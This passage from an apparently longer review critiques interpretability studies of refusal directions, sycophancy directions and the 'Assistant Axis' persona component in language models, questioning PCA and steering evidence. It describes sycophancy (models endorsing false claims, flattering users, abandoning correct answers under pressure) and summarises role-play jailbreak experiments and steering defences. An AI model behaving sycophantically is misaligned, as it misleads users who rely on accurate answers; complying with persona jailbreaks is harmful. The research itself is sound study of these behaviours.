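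The researchers also ran PCA on the five directions. PC1 explained about 57% of the variance, and they suggested that it was a core refusal direction. The published cosines suggest that PC1 instead reflects differences between the directions. If the five vectors have equal length, centred PCA gives a PC1 that explains 57% of the variance and contrasts weapons and cybercrime with self-harm, privacy and fraud. Centring removes the average of the five directions, which is where a shared core would be. Without centring, PC1 would be close to that average and would explain about 60%.

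*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts for each. Some of the refused requests were harmful, while others were beyond the model's abilities or too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the directions for different kinds of refusal ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for impossible or unclear requests.

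Most of these directions share the same harmless prompts, which makes moderate similarities hard to interpret. If the averages for two kinds of refused prompt and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two refusal directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. This holds even if the two kinds of refused prompt have nothing in common except their distance from the harmless ones. Similarities close to 0.9 are better evidence of a shared component.

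Topic alone doesn't seem to explain the clusters, because each kind of refusal covered many topics. Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then built new directions from them. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of responses citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites added only 4 to 7 responses of the target kind, and two added none. Their conclusion that the directions mainly reflect the reason for refusing therefore depends heavily on the first of these six rewrites.

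In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal is also nonlinear. They compared PCA with two nonlinear mapping methods, t-SNE and UMAP, on six models with up to about 3 billion parameters. They scored how well each method separated harmful from harmless prompts, where 0 means complete overlap and more negative scores mean greater separation. The best scores were −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA and −0.60 to −0.89 with the nonlinear methods.

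This is weak evidence of nonlinearity. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep close neighbours together, which can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. The score also puts PCA at a disadvantage. It would be about −0.45 on a two-dimensional plot where PC1 separates the classes perfectly and PC2 is only random noise. Hildebrandt and colleagues' results across layers are more useful. With PCA, separation was best in the first layer of the smallest Qwen model but in layer 24 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. Results from one layer may therefore not apply to the rest of a model, or to the same depth in another model.

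Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions by optimisation instead of by comparing averages. They looked for perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ negative and at least one positive,

influences refusal. These combinations form a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, although the least effective directions got weaker as they added dimensions.

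Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but intervening on either one changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. They then searched for directions where intervening on one barely changes the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer, and found several that still influenced refusal. However, they optimised all of these directions to produce the same target responses, which they had generated using the difference in means. The directions could therefore still all act through one mechanism.

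### How one direction can control refusal

A single direction can be enough to control refusal even if the model represents refusal in several dimensions. Suppose a model refuses whenever one coordinate, c, exceeds 3. Two other coordinates represent the reason for refusing, t₁ for danger and t₂ for missing information. A researcher who compares dangerous requests with harmless ones might find the direction (c + t₁)/√2, while one who studies incomplete requests might find (c + t₂)/√2. The cosine between these directions is only 0.5, but moving 5 units along either raises c by about 3.5. If c starts at zero, the model refuses in both cases but gives different reasons.

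Joad and colleagues' steering results resemble this example. At high strength, adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. The style of refusal depended on the direction. One built from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while one built from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues also found some features common to all kinds of refusal and others specific to a few.

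The paper describes the 11 directions as having nearly identical effects on refusal rates, but this holds mainly when steering is strong enough to make the model refuse almost everything. At a lower strength, the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction.

A shared coordinate might also explain part of the cone result. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of about 0.45 with c, so every positive combination of them raises c. A five-dimensional cone therefore doesn't require five separate mechanisms. But one shared coordinate probably doesn't explain every refusal. Joad and colleagues found that intervening on a direction derived from harmful requests affected refusals of impossible or incomplete requests less than it affected safety refusals. "Refusal of harmful requests" would be a more accurate name for that direction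 than "refusal".

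## Is sycophancy a single direction?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers use the word for several behaviours. A model may endorse a false claim because the user made it, praise the user excessively, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Agreeing with a true claim isn't sycophantic, but it can look the same, since the model repeats the user's answer either way. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort responses as follows:

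| | User's claim is true | User's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

### Contrast sets without true claims

Some sycophancy directions are computed only from examples in which the user is wrong. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses 100 questions and takes the difference in means between answers that endorse a user's false belief and answers that correct it. Every answer that agrees with the user is also wrong, so the resulting direction mixes agreement with falsehood.

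Suppose a dataset contains only false user claims, so a model gives a false answer whenever it agrees. If agreeing shifts the model's activations by 3, and giving a false answer shifts them by 1 in a perpendicular direction, then the difference in means between sycophantic and honest answers has a cosine of 0.95 with the agreement direction. Subtracting this difference might reduce sycophancy, but it would also make the model less willing to agree with users who are right. Adding true claims to the dataset would solve this, because agreement and falsehood could then vary independently.

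### Separating false agreement, true agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues built nine datasets of true and false claims, one of simple arithmetic and eight of factual statements. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. They also varied whether the response praised the user. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples when the user expressed no view.

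For each behaviour, they computed the difference in means between the examples that showed it and all the others. They then stacked the directions from the nine datasets and took the first principal component. They don't mention centring the directions first, so this component should lie close to the average direction.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2–10, but only 0.07 by layer 25. The similarity rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

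A cosine of 0.07 doesn't mean that the two kinds of agreement have nothing in common. Suppose the four types of response in the grid are equally common. Let a be half the difference between the average agreeing and disagreeing response, and b half the difference between genuine and sycophantic agreement. The directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement are then proportional to a + b and a − b. If a and b are perpendicular, the cosine between these directions is

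(|a|² − |b|²) / (|a|² + |b|²)

A cosine of 0.99 means that b, the correctness component, is about 7% as long as a, the shared agreement component, and a cosine of 0.07 means that it is about 93% as long. By layer 25, the model's activations would separate true from false agreement almost as strongly as agreement from disagreement, but the shared agreement component would remain. "Two kinds of agreement" and "agreement plus correctness" would describe the same plane with different axes, as rotated factors do in factor analysis.

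Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are the largest change in either of the other behaviours.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
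| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The small side effects are weaker evidence of separate kinds of agreement than they appear, because a single agreement direction could have produced the same results. Before steering, the models already agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. Adding a single agreement direction would raise agreement with false claims but could barely raise the already high agreement with true ones, and subtracting it would lower agreement with true claims but could barely lower the already low agreement with false ones.

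A test on TruthfulQA questions avoids this problem. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with a false claim and 6.2% with a true one. Adding the sycophantic direction raised agreement with false claims by 2.9 percentage points and with true claims by 0.1. Adding the genuine direction raised agreement with false claims by 0.9 points and with true claims by 2.9. These effects are small, but a single agreement direction would not produce both patterns.

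Independent control of sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement doesn't require a separate mechanism for each, because one direction for agreement and another for correctness could together provide it. A push towards agreement and a push towards false answers reinforce each other when the user is wrong, and cancel when the user is right.

The evidence from longer conversations is mixed. On SYCON-Bench, in which users keep pressing a false belief, the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 changes respectively.

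Praise is more clearly separate from agreement. False agreement started near zero, so it had room to rise, but adding the praise direction hardly raised it in the Qwen models. However, the researchers measured praise by making the model complete "you are…" with a single adjective, which is a narrow test of flattery. They acknowledge that they had no natural benchmark for praise, studied only three behaviours, and used only linear methods.

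### Giving way under pressure

Abandoning a correct answer when challenged is also sycophantic, but a direction for this behaviour may be harder to find. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trivia questions and then challenged their answers. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases.

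The researchers computed a direction as the difference in mean activations, just before the second answer, between cases where the model gave way and cases where it held firm. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to compute it, but 0.53 on questions left out. With more data, the best AUROCs on left-out questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, below the minimum of 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance for a useful direction.

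The same procedure achieved an AUROC of 1.00 when detecting whether the prompt contained a challenge, so it can find a strong signal. Larger models or activations from other positions might still contain a direction for giving way to a challenge.

The models also differed in how they responded to each kind of pressure. Qwen gave way most often to "Are you sure?" (49.7%, compared with 37.7% for an emotional appeal), while Llama gave way more often to the emotional appeal (52.4%, compared with 37.8% for "Are you sure?").

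Whether sycophancy looks like one direction or two may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares sycophancy on factual questions with sycophancy on opinion questions. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked nearly as well on the other kind of question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed Llama's rate of sycophancy on opinion questions by up to 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by at most 19.

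Baez and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in the final layer lay along the direction that best separated sycophantic responses from others. In Gemma, that direction accounted for 0.1%, while the largest component of the remaining variance accounted for 46.6%, so PC1 would almost certainly not have captured sycophancy.

For Llama they report 84.7%, but that result is puzzling. The reported gap between the classes, 6.4 standard deviations, should allow almost perfect classification, yet their probes reached AUROCs of only 0.91 and 0.92 on new examples. Wording is another possible confound, because a classifier given only the text of Gemma's responses scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, close to the activation probes' 0.98 and 0.93.

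### Controlling sycophancy with PCA

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) use many principal components instead of one direction. They wrote 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, all ending in "Answer: (A)". In the sycophantic version, option A is a wrong answer that the user favours. In the honest version, option A is the right answer and the user favours a wrong one. No pair includes agreement with a true claim, so agreement and falsehood are again confounded.

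They subtracted the honest activation from the sycophantic one in each pair, centred the differences and kept the top 100 components for Llama and Qwen, or 150 for Gemma. Since 200 centred differences have at most 199 components, this is at least half of all the directions in which the pairs varied. While the model runs, they replace each activation h with

h̃ = μ + β²p + βr

Here μ is the average difference between the pairs, p is the part of h − μ that lies within the components, and r is the rest. Setting β to 1 changes nothing, while higher values should make the model more honest and lower values more sycophantic.

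The method controlled behaviour well, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between β and honesty across three models and three datasets. The largest shifts averaged 15.4 percentage points in each direction, compared with 8.7 for four other methods. The correlation fell to −0.21 when Chen and colleagues kept only the part within the components (β²p), and to 0.18 when they kept only the part outside them (βr). With the components alone, strong settings often broke the model. At β = 1.8, Llama gave neither the honest nor the sycophantic answer to any question in two of the datasets.

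Chen and colleagues interpreted the top ten components by calculating which tokens each would make more likely. They report reasoning words such as "rationale" and "fact" at the positive ends, and agreement words such as "indeed" and "sure" at the negative ends, mixed with unrelated code tokens such as "MockMvc". Clear agreement words appear only in the examples for Qwen, and Gemma's positive ends also include "sunny" and "breezy". The sign of a component is arbitrary, so grouping the positive ends of different components needs a justification. They did not interpret the other 90 to 140 components.

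Chen and colleagues conclude that the components contain noise as well as a sycophancy signal, and that the rest of the activation compensates for this. The method may also work for another reason. Centring removed the average sycophantic-minus-honest difference, μ, before the PCA, but applying the method brings it back. The formula adds (1 − β) times the part of μ outside the components and (1 − β²) times the part inside. When β is above 1, both coefficients are negative, so the method subtracts μ, which is ordinary difference-in-means steering. None of the ablations isolates this effect. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because steering with the difference in means alone gave much less consistent control (a correlation of −0.12).

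### Sycophancy as a mix of traits

*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) proposes another way to represent sycophancy, by adding and subtracting the directions for personality traits, for example agreeableness minus conscientiousness. Some of the combinations come with testable predictions. Flexibility and sentimentality combined with low inquisitiveness, for instance, should particularly increase agreement with emotionally charged statements.

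The 2025 paper doesn't test these predictions, so for now the proposal is mainly a plan for future experiments. The paper reports only cosine similarities between a sycophancy vector and six trait vectors in four models with up to 3 billion parameters. Extraversion was the most similar to sycophancy and conscientiousness had little relation to it, so the results don't support the example above.

In a follow-up, *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) test whether Gemma 2 9B represents three motives for agreement differently: warmth, approval-seeking and avoiding conflict. They gave the model a different persona prompt for each motive in 948 situations. Classifiers separated the three motives' activations perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but they may have detected only the wording of the prompts. Without persona prompts, accuracy was still 96.7%, though the researchers acknowledge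 that the text of the situations might explain this.

The three motives shared a dominant sycophancy direction and differed mainly in components with less variance, so the largest component would not capture the distinction between the motives even if it is real. The researchers have not yet tried to steer the model from one motive to another.

### What steering with one vector establishes

The best evidence for treating sycophancy as one direction is that a single vector can change it. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed such a vector as a difference in means from multiple-choice questions with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the vector raised GPT-4's average sycophancy rating of open-ended answers from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10, and subtracting it lowered the rating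 to 0.26.

The effect did not appear in every test. On multiple-choice questions in the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 after subtracting the vector and 0.60 after adding it. Work on persona vectors in 2025 automated this approach, using differences in means to monitor and change character traits such as sycophancy.

As with refusal, these results show that a vector influences the measured behaviour, but not that it represents only that behaviour. A vector that combines agreement, falsehood and praise could change all three, and an evaluator who measured sycophancy with a single score would see one improvement. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain the success of earlier steering similarly. They cite a proof that a difference in means still overlaps with the relevant concepts when the labels mix them.

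Quite different vectors can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors for general roles, some critical and others conformist. According to Aamir and Bin Adil, the vectors for doubtful or critical roles reduced sycophancy 68–98% as much as a vector made for sycophancy, although they were largely independent of it geometrically. These role vectors also preserved accuracy when the user was right.

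Using more than one vector may improve control, but the evidence is limited. With a combined vector, Baez and colleagues could get Llama to give way only 11% of the time on facts and 14% on opinions without too many unclear responses. With separate factual and opinion vectors, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Some of this improvement may come from adjusting two strengths instead of one, which gives more settings to choose the best result from.

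## How well supported is the Assistant Axis?

Vectors for critical or conformist roles can change how sycophantic a model is, so a model's activations seem to reflect the character it is playing. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) maps hundreds of characters in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and calls the result "persona space". The first principal component of this space seems to measure how close a model is to the helpful Assistant its developers trained it to be.

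### From 275 roles to one component

The procedure had five steps:

1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and consultant. The same model wrote five prompts for each role.
2. Under each prompt, the models answered 240 questions designed to bring out differences in character. This gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. An LLM judge sorted the responses into "fully role-playing", "somewhat role-playing" (the model still identifies as an AI) and "no role-playing". The researchers dropped the last group.
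4. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for the "fully" and "somewhat" responses. They kept an average only if it came from at least ten responses.
5. They subtracted the mean of these role vectors and ran PCA on the 377 vectors for Llama, 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen.

The researchers named the components by looking at which roles lay at each end. PC1 had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. But persona space has more than one important dimension. It took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama to explain 70% of the variance.

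| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of role loadings, Qwen and Llama | Above 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of role loadings, Gemma and the other two | Above 0.92 | Below 0.61 | Near zero |
| Distance of the default Assistant from the nearer end | 0.03 | At least 0.27 | At least 0.27 |

The last row is the best evidence for the name. Lu and colleagues also asked each model the same questions, had it answer as itself, and recorded its average activation. This average was not among the role vectors used in the PCA, so the PCA did not force it towards an end of PC1. On a scale where the two most extreme roles score 0 and 1, the average was 0.03 from one end of PC1 but 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine components.

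A separate run with 240 character traits gave a similar first component. Traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" were at one end, and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" were at the other. The trait loadings correlated above 0.81 between models, although Llama's component looked more like a contrast between agreeable and antagonistic traits.

### PC1 and the contrast vector

Lu and colleagues then computed a contrast vector by subtracting the average "fully role-playing" vector from the default Assistant's average activation. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in all three models. Two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine near zero, so chance doesn't explain the match. But at a cosine of 0.71, only about half of PC1's squared length lies along the contrast vector.

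The judge's sorting may have helped produce the match. Each role can contribute at most one "fully role-playing" vector and one "somewhat role-playing" vector. With 275 roles, at least 188 of Qwen's 463 vectors and 102 of Llama's 377 must therefore be "somewhat role-playing". In those responses the model still calls itself an AI, so the table already contains a contrast between Assistant-like and fully role-played answers. Running PCA on the "fully role-playing" vectors alone would show how much PC1 depends on that contrast.

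The researchers used the contrast vector for their main experiments and named it the "Assistant Axis". They recommend the contrast vector for other models because PC1 may not have the same meaning in every model. It didn't in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, where the default Assistant was not at an end of PC1 and steering the base model with PC1 gave ambiguous results.

The January abstract of *The Assistant Axis* calls the axis the leading component of persona space, but the conference abstract doesn't. The stronger description has already spread to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual mind in a language model, which describes the axis as the first principal component that distinguishes the roles.

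### Does the axis affect behaviour?

Lu and colleagues tested how the contrast vector affects identity. They assigned the models 50 professional roles, which the models would normally play while still calling themselves an AI, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

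They also used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a character willing to cause harm. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the jailbreak. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the harmful share significantly, mostly through harmless answers rather than refusals.

Constant steering also changes activations that were already normal, so the researchers developed "activation capping", which sets a minimum instead:

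h ← h − v · min(v′h − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one and τ is the minimum score. If an activation scores 2 on the axis and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3v. If it scores 6, the formula leaves it unchanged. Capping eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. Capping along PC1 reduced harmful responses less than capping along the contrast vector.

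### Persona drift

Lu and colleagues next tracked the models' positions on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding, and mostly did in those about writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The result held with three different simulated users. Conversation length alone can't explain the movement, since the models stayed fairly stable in coding conversations.

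The word "drift" may still mislead, because it suggests a gradual process inside the model. The text of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position on the axis. A model's position may therefore fall mainly because the user's messages become more emotional or more philosophical.

Position on the Assistant Axis modestly predicts harmful answers. In the experiment, Qwen answered one question in a role and was then asked a harmful question. The first answer's position correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers, which is 15% to 27% of the variance. First answers near the Assistant end rarely led to harmful ones, but distance from that end did not determine how often harmful answers followed. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far away, yet "demon" led to more harmful answers.

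Stability over 15 turns of coding also may not extend to longer work. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) reports that a frontier model's "helpful programming assistant" persona does not last through hours of debugging with tools.

### The list of roles shapes PC1

The mix of roles affects which difference PC1 captures, just as class balance does in pooled PCA. If the list has many fantastical characters, PC1 may separate them from professional ones. If it has only a few, PC1 of the same model could instead separate collective characters, such as a swarm, from individuals.

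The result depends partly on which characters Claude Sonnet 4 generated. The high correlations between models don't remove this concern, because all three models played the same roles. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found a different structure in its PCA of 385 trait directions, with an "intellectual" first component that explains 37% of the variance and a social second component that explains 22%. The difference could come from the traits, the model or the method used to compute the directions.

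PC1 is also not the main axis of a model's activations in general. On 18,777 Assistant responses to real chat prompts, the components of persona space together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. Lu and colleagues think most of the rest relates to the content and syntax of the responses.

### Could it be tone?

A bard and a consultant differ in writing style as well as in character. Each role vector is an average over the response's tokens, so it must partly reflect style. PC1 could be a contrast between plain, explanatory prose and poetic or dramatic prose, with the default Assistant at the plain end.

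Several results fit this explanation. Steering a model strongly away from the Assistant produces theatrical writing. Requests for checklists and technical explanations keep a model near the Assistant end, while requests for a distinctive literary voice move it away. Lu and colleagues also ran the base version of Gemma on responses written by the post-trained version, and the first components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93. They infer that the axis probably exists before post-training. But both versions processed the same text, so a difference in tone among the responses would have produced the same agreement.

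Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the contrast vector for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages and compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder. The features closest to the Assistant end included one for explanatory or encyclopaedic phrasing in 28 languages, and those closest to the other end included one for poetic language in 24. A language model wrote these feature descriptions, so they are only a rough guide. They also used a second method, which estimates the words that a direction makes a model more likely to say. It gave "assistance" and "recommendations" at the Assistant end, which suggests more than a formal tone, and often the Chinese word for "eternal" at the other.

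The best evidence that the Assistant Axis captures more than tone comes from moderate steering. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The identity changed, but the prose stayed plain and professional. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) also found that a related direction, from assistant to user, correlated at only 0.29 with communication style after adjusting for length. But that direction contrasts different roles from the Assistant Axis, so the result may not carry over.

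Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying role and tone independently, for example by asking the default Assistant to answer in verse and a ghost to answer in the style of a technical report. If the Assistant's verse answers fell near the bard roles on PC1, "tone" would be the better name. Until someone runs this test, "professional versus theatrical character" is a safer description of PC1 than "the Assistant". Anthropic's summary of the research similarly associates the axis with "helpful, professional human archetypes".

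### The axis in other languages

Yoo and colleagues replicated the contrast vector, though not PC1. Using only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, they obtained an English axis with a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one. Two of their own independent runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969 to each other. The contrast vector in this model therefore depends very little on which of the original roles a researcher uses.

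The axis depends much more on language. The similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and it was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. Noise explains little of the Swahili result. Two Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, so the standard correction for attenuation raises the similarity only to 0.378/√(0.969 × 0.886), or about 0.41. Translation errors may explain more, since the prompts were machine-translated and no native speakers checked them.

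These differences matter for capping. With the published English minimum, the default Assistant needs no correction in English, but its average activation falls below that minimum in all 30 other languages, so capping would alter its ordinary behaviour in them.

The causal result also replicated on a new jailbreak in nine languages. Steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering away from the Assistant along each language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis did, so the two have similar effects despite pointing in different directions.

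### Checking components against what people ask for

Lu and colleagues interpreted their components themselves. A stricter method is to collect names for the components from people who have not seen them. Mallavarapu and Gu did this for components of writing style in *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026). They sampled 30 responses to a single prompt, averaged each response's activations and ran PCA. They then steered the model in both directions along each of the first two components, and a language model gave each component a one-word label based on the results.

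Eight annotators listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts, making 245 distinct requests. With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the component labels matched a request. The components covered an average of 43.6% of each person's requests, close to the maximum of about 51.7% possible with two components. With PCA on embeddings of the text alone, the match rate was only 38.4% and the coverage 21.2%, and the components mainly captured length and vocabulary.

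These figures should be compared with a better baseline. A label counted as a match if its embedding was similar enough to a request's, and a general word such as "formality" would suit many prompts. Comparing each prompt's requests with labels from other prompts would show how many matches are specific to the prompt. The method also failed on DeepSeek 7B Chat, where formatting dominated the components and only 35.3% of labels matched. Mallavarapu and Gu did not control for length.

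*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) later turned the components into sliders for editing text, treating each label as an "interface hypothesis" that the writer can test. In a study with 16 people, participants generally agreed that the labels described what the sliders did (a median of 5 out of 7). They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described (4.5, not reliably above neutral), so a recognisable label may still be too narrow.

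The style results also make the tone explanation of the Assistant Axis more plausible, because style was among the largest sources of variation in Qwen3.5-4B even when nobody asked the model to play a role.

### Valence in emotion vectors

Emotion research offers a stronger test of a component's name, because psychologists have long collected ratings of emotion words for valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense). Several papers from 2026 compute a vector for each emotion, run PCA on the vectors and compare the components with such ratings.

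PC1 usually correlates with valence. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 between PC1 and human valence ratings across 21 sets of vectors (range 0.47 to 0.98). Each set has only six emotions, so a set's correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used 27 emotions and found a correlation of 0.89 at one layer and above 0.80 at most middle layers. Its ratings came from the model under study, so they are a less independent check. Arousal is harder to find, and no single component in that study correlated with it above 0.54.

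Running PCA on very few vectors can make the match between PC1 and a hand-made direction look better than it is. *Under Pressure* (2026) ran PCA on vectors for seven emotional framings of a prompt. PC1 explained 59.5% of the variance and had a cosine similarity of 0.951 with a hand-made negative-minus-positive direction. That direction was built from five of the same seven vectors. The two left out, "approval" and "urgency", had a cosine similarity of 0.957 with each other, which is odd if the framings differ mainly in how pleasant they are.

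Two of the papers set conditions for naming a component that the data might not meet. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses a layer's PC1 as the valence direction only if it correlates significantly with human ratings. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) doesn't count a finding as replicated just because the method recovers some structure. It also cites Han and colleagues, who derived a direction from rewards instead of emotion words. That direction closely matched the valence axis (R² = 0.948) and was partly present before alignment training.

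The Assistant Axis has no comparable set of ratings, but researchers could collect one. People could rate the 275 roles for how closely they resemble an AI assistant, and separately for how formally and how dramatically each character would speak. If PC1 still correlated with the resemblance ratings after adjusting for the other two, the name "Assistant" would be much better supported.
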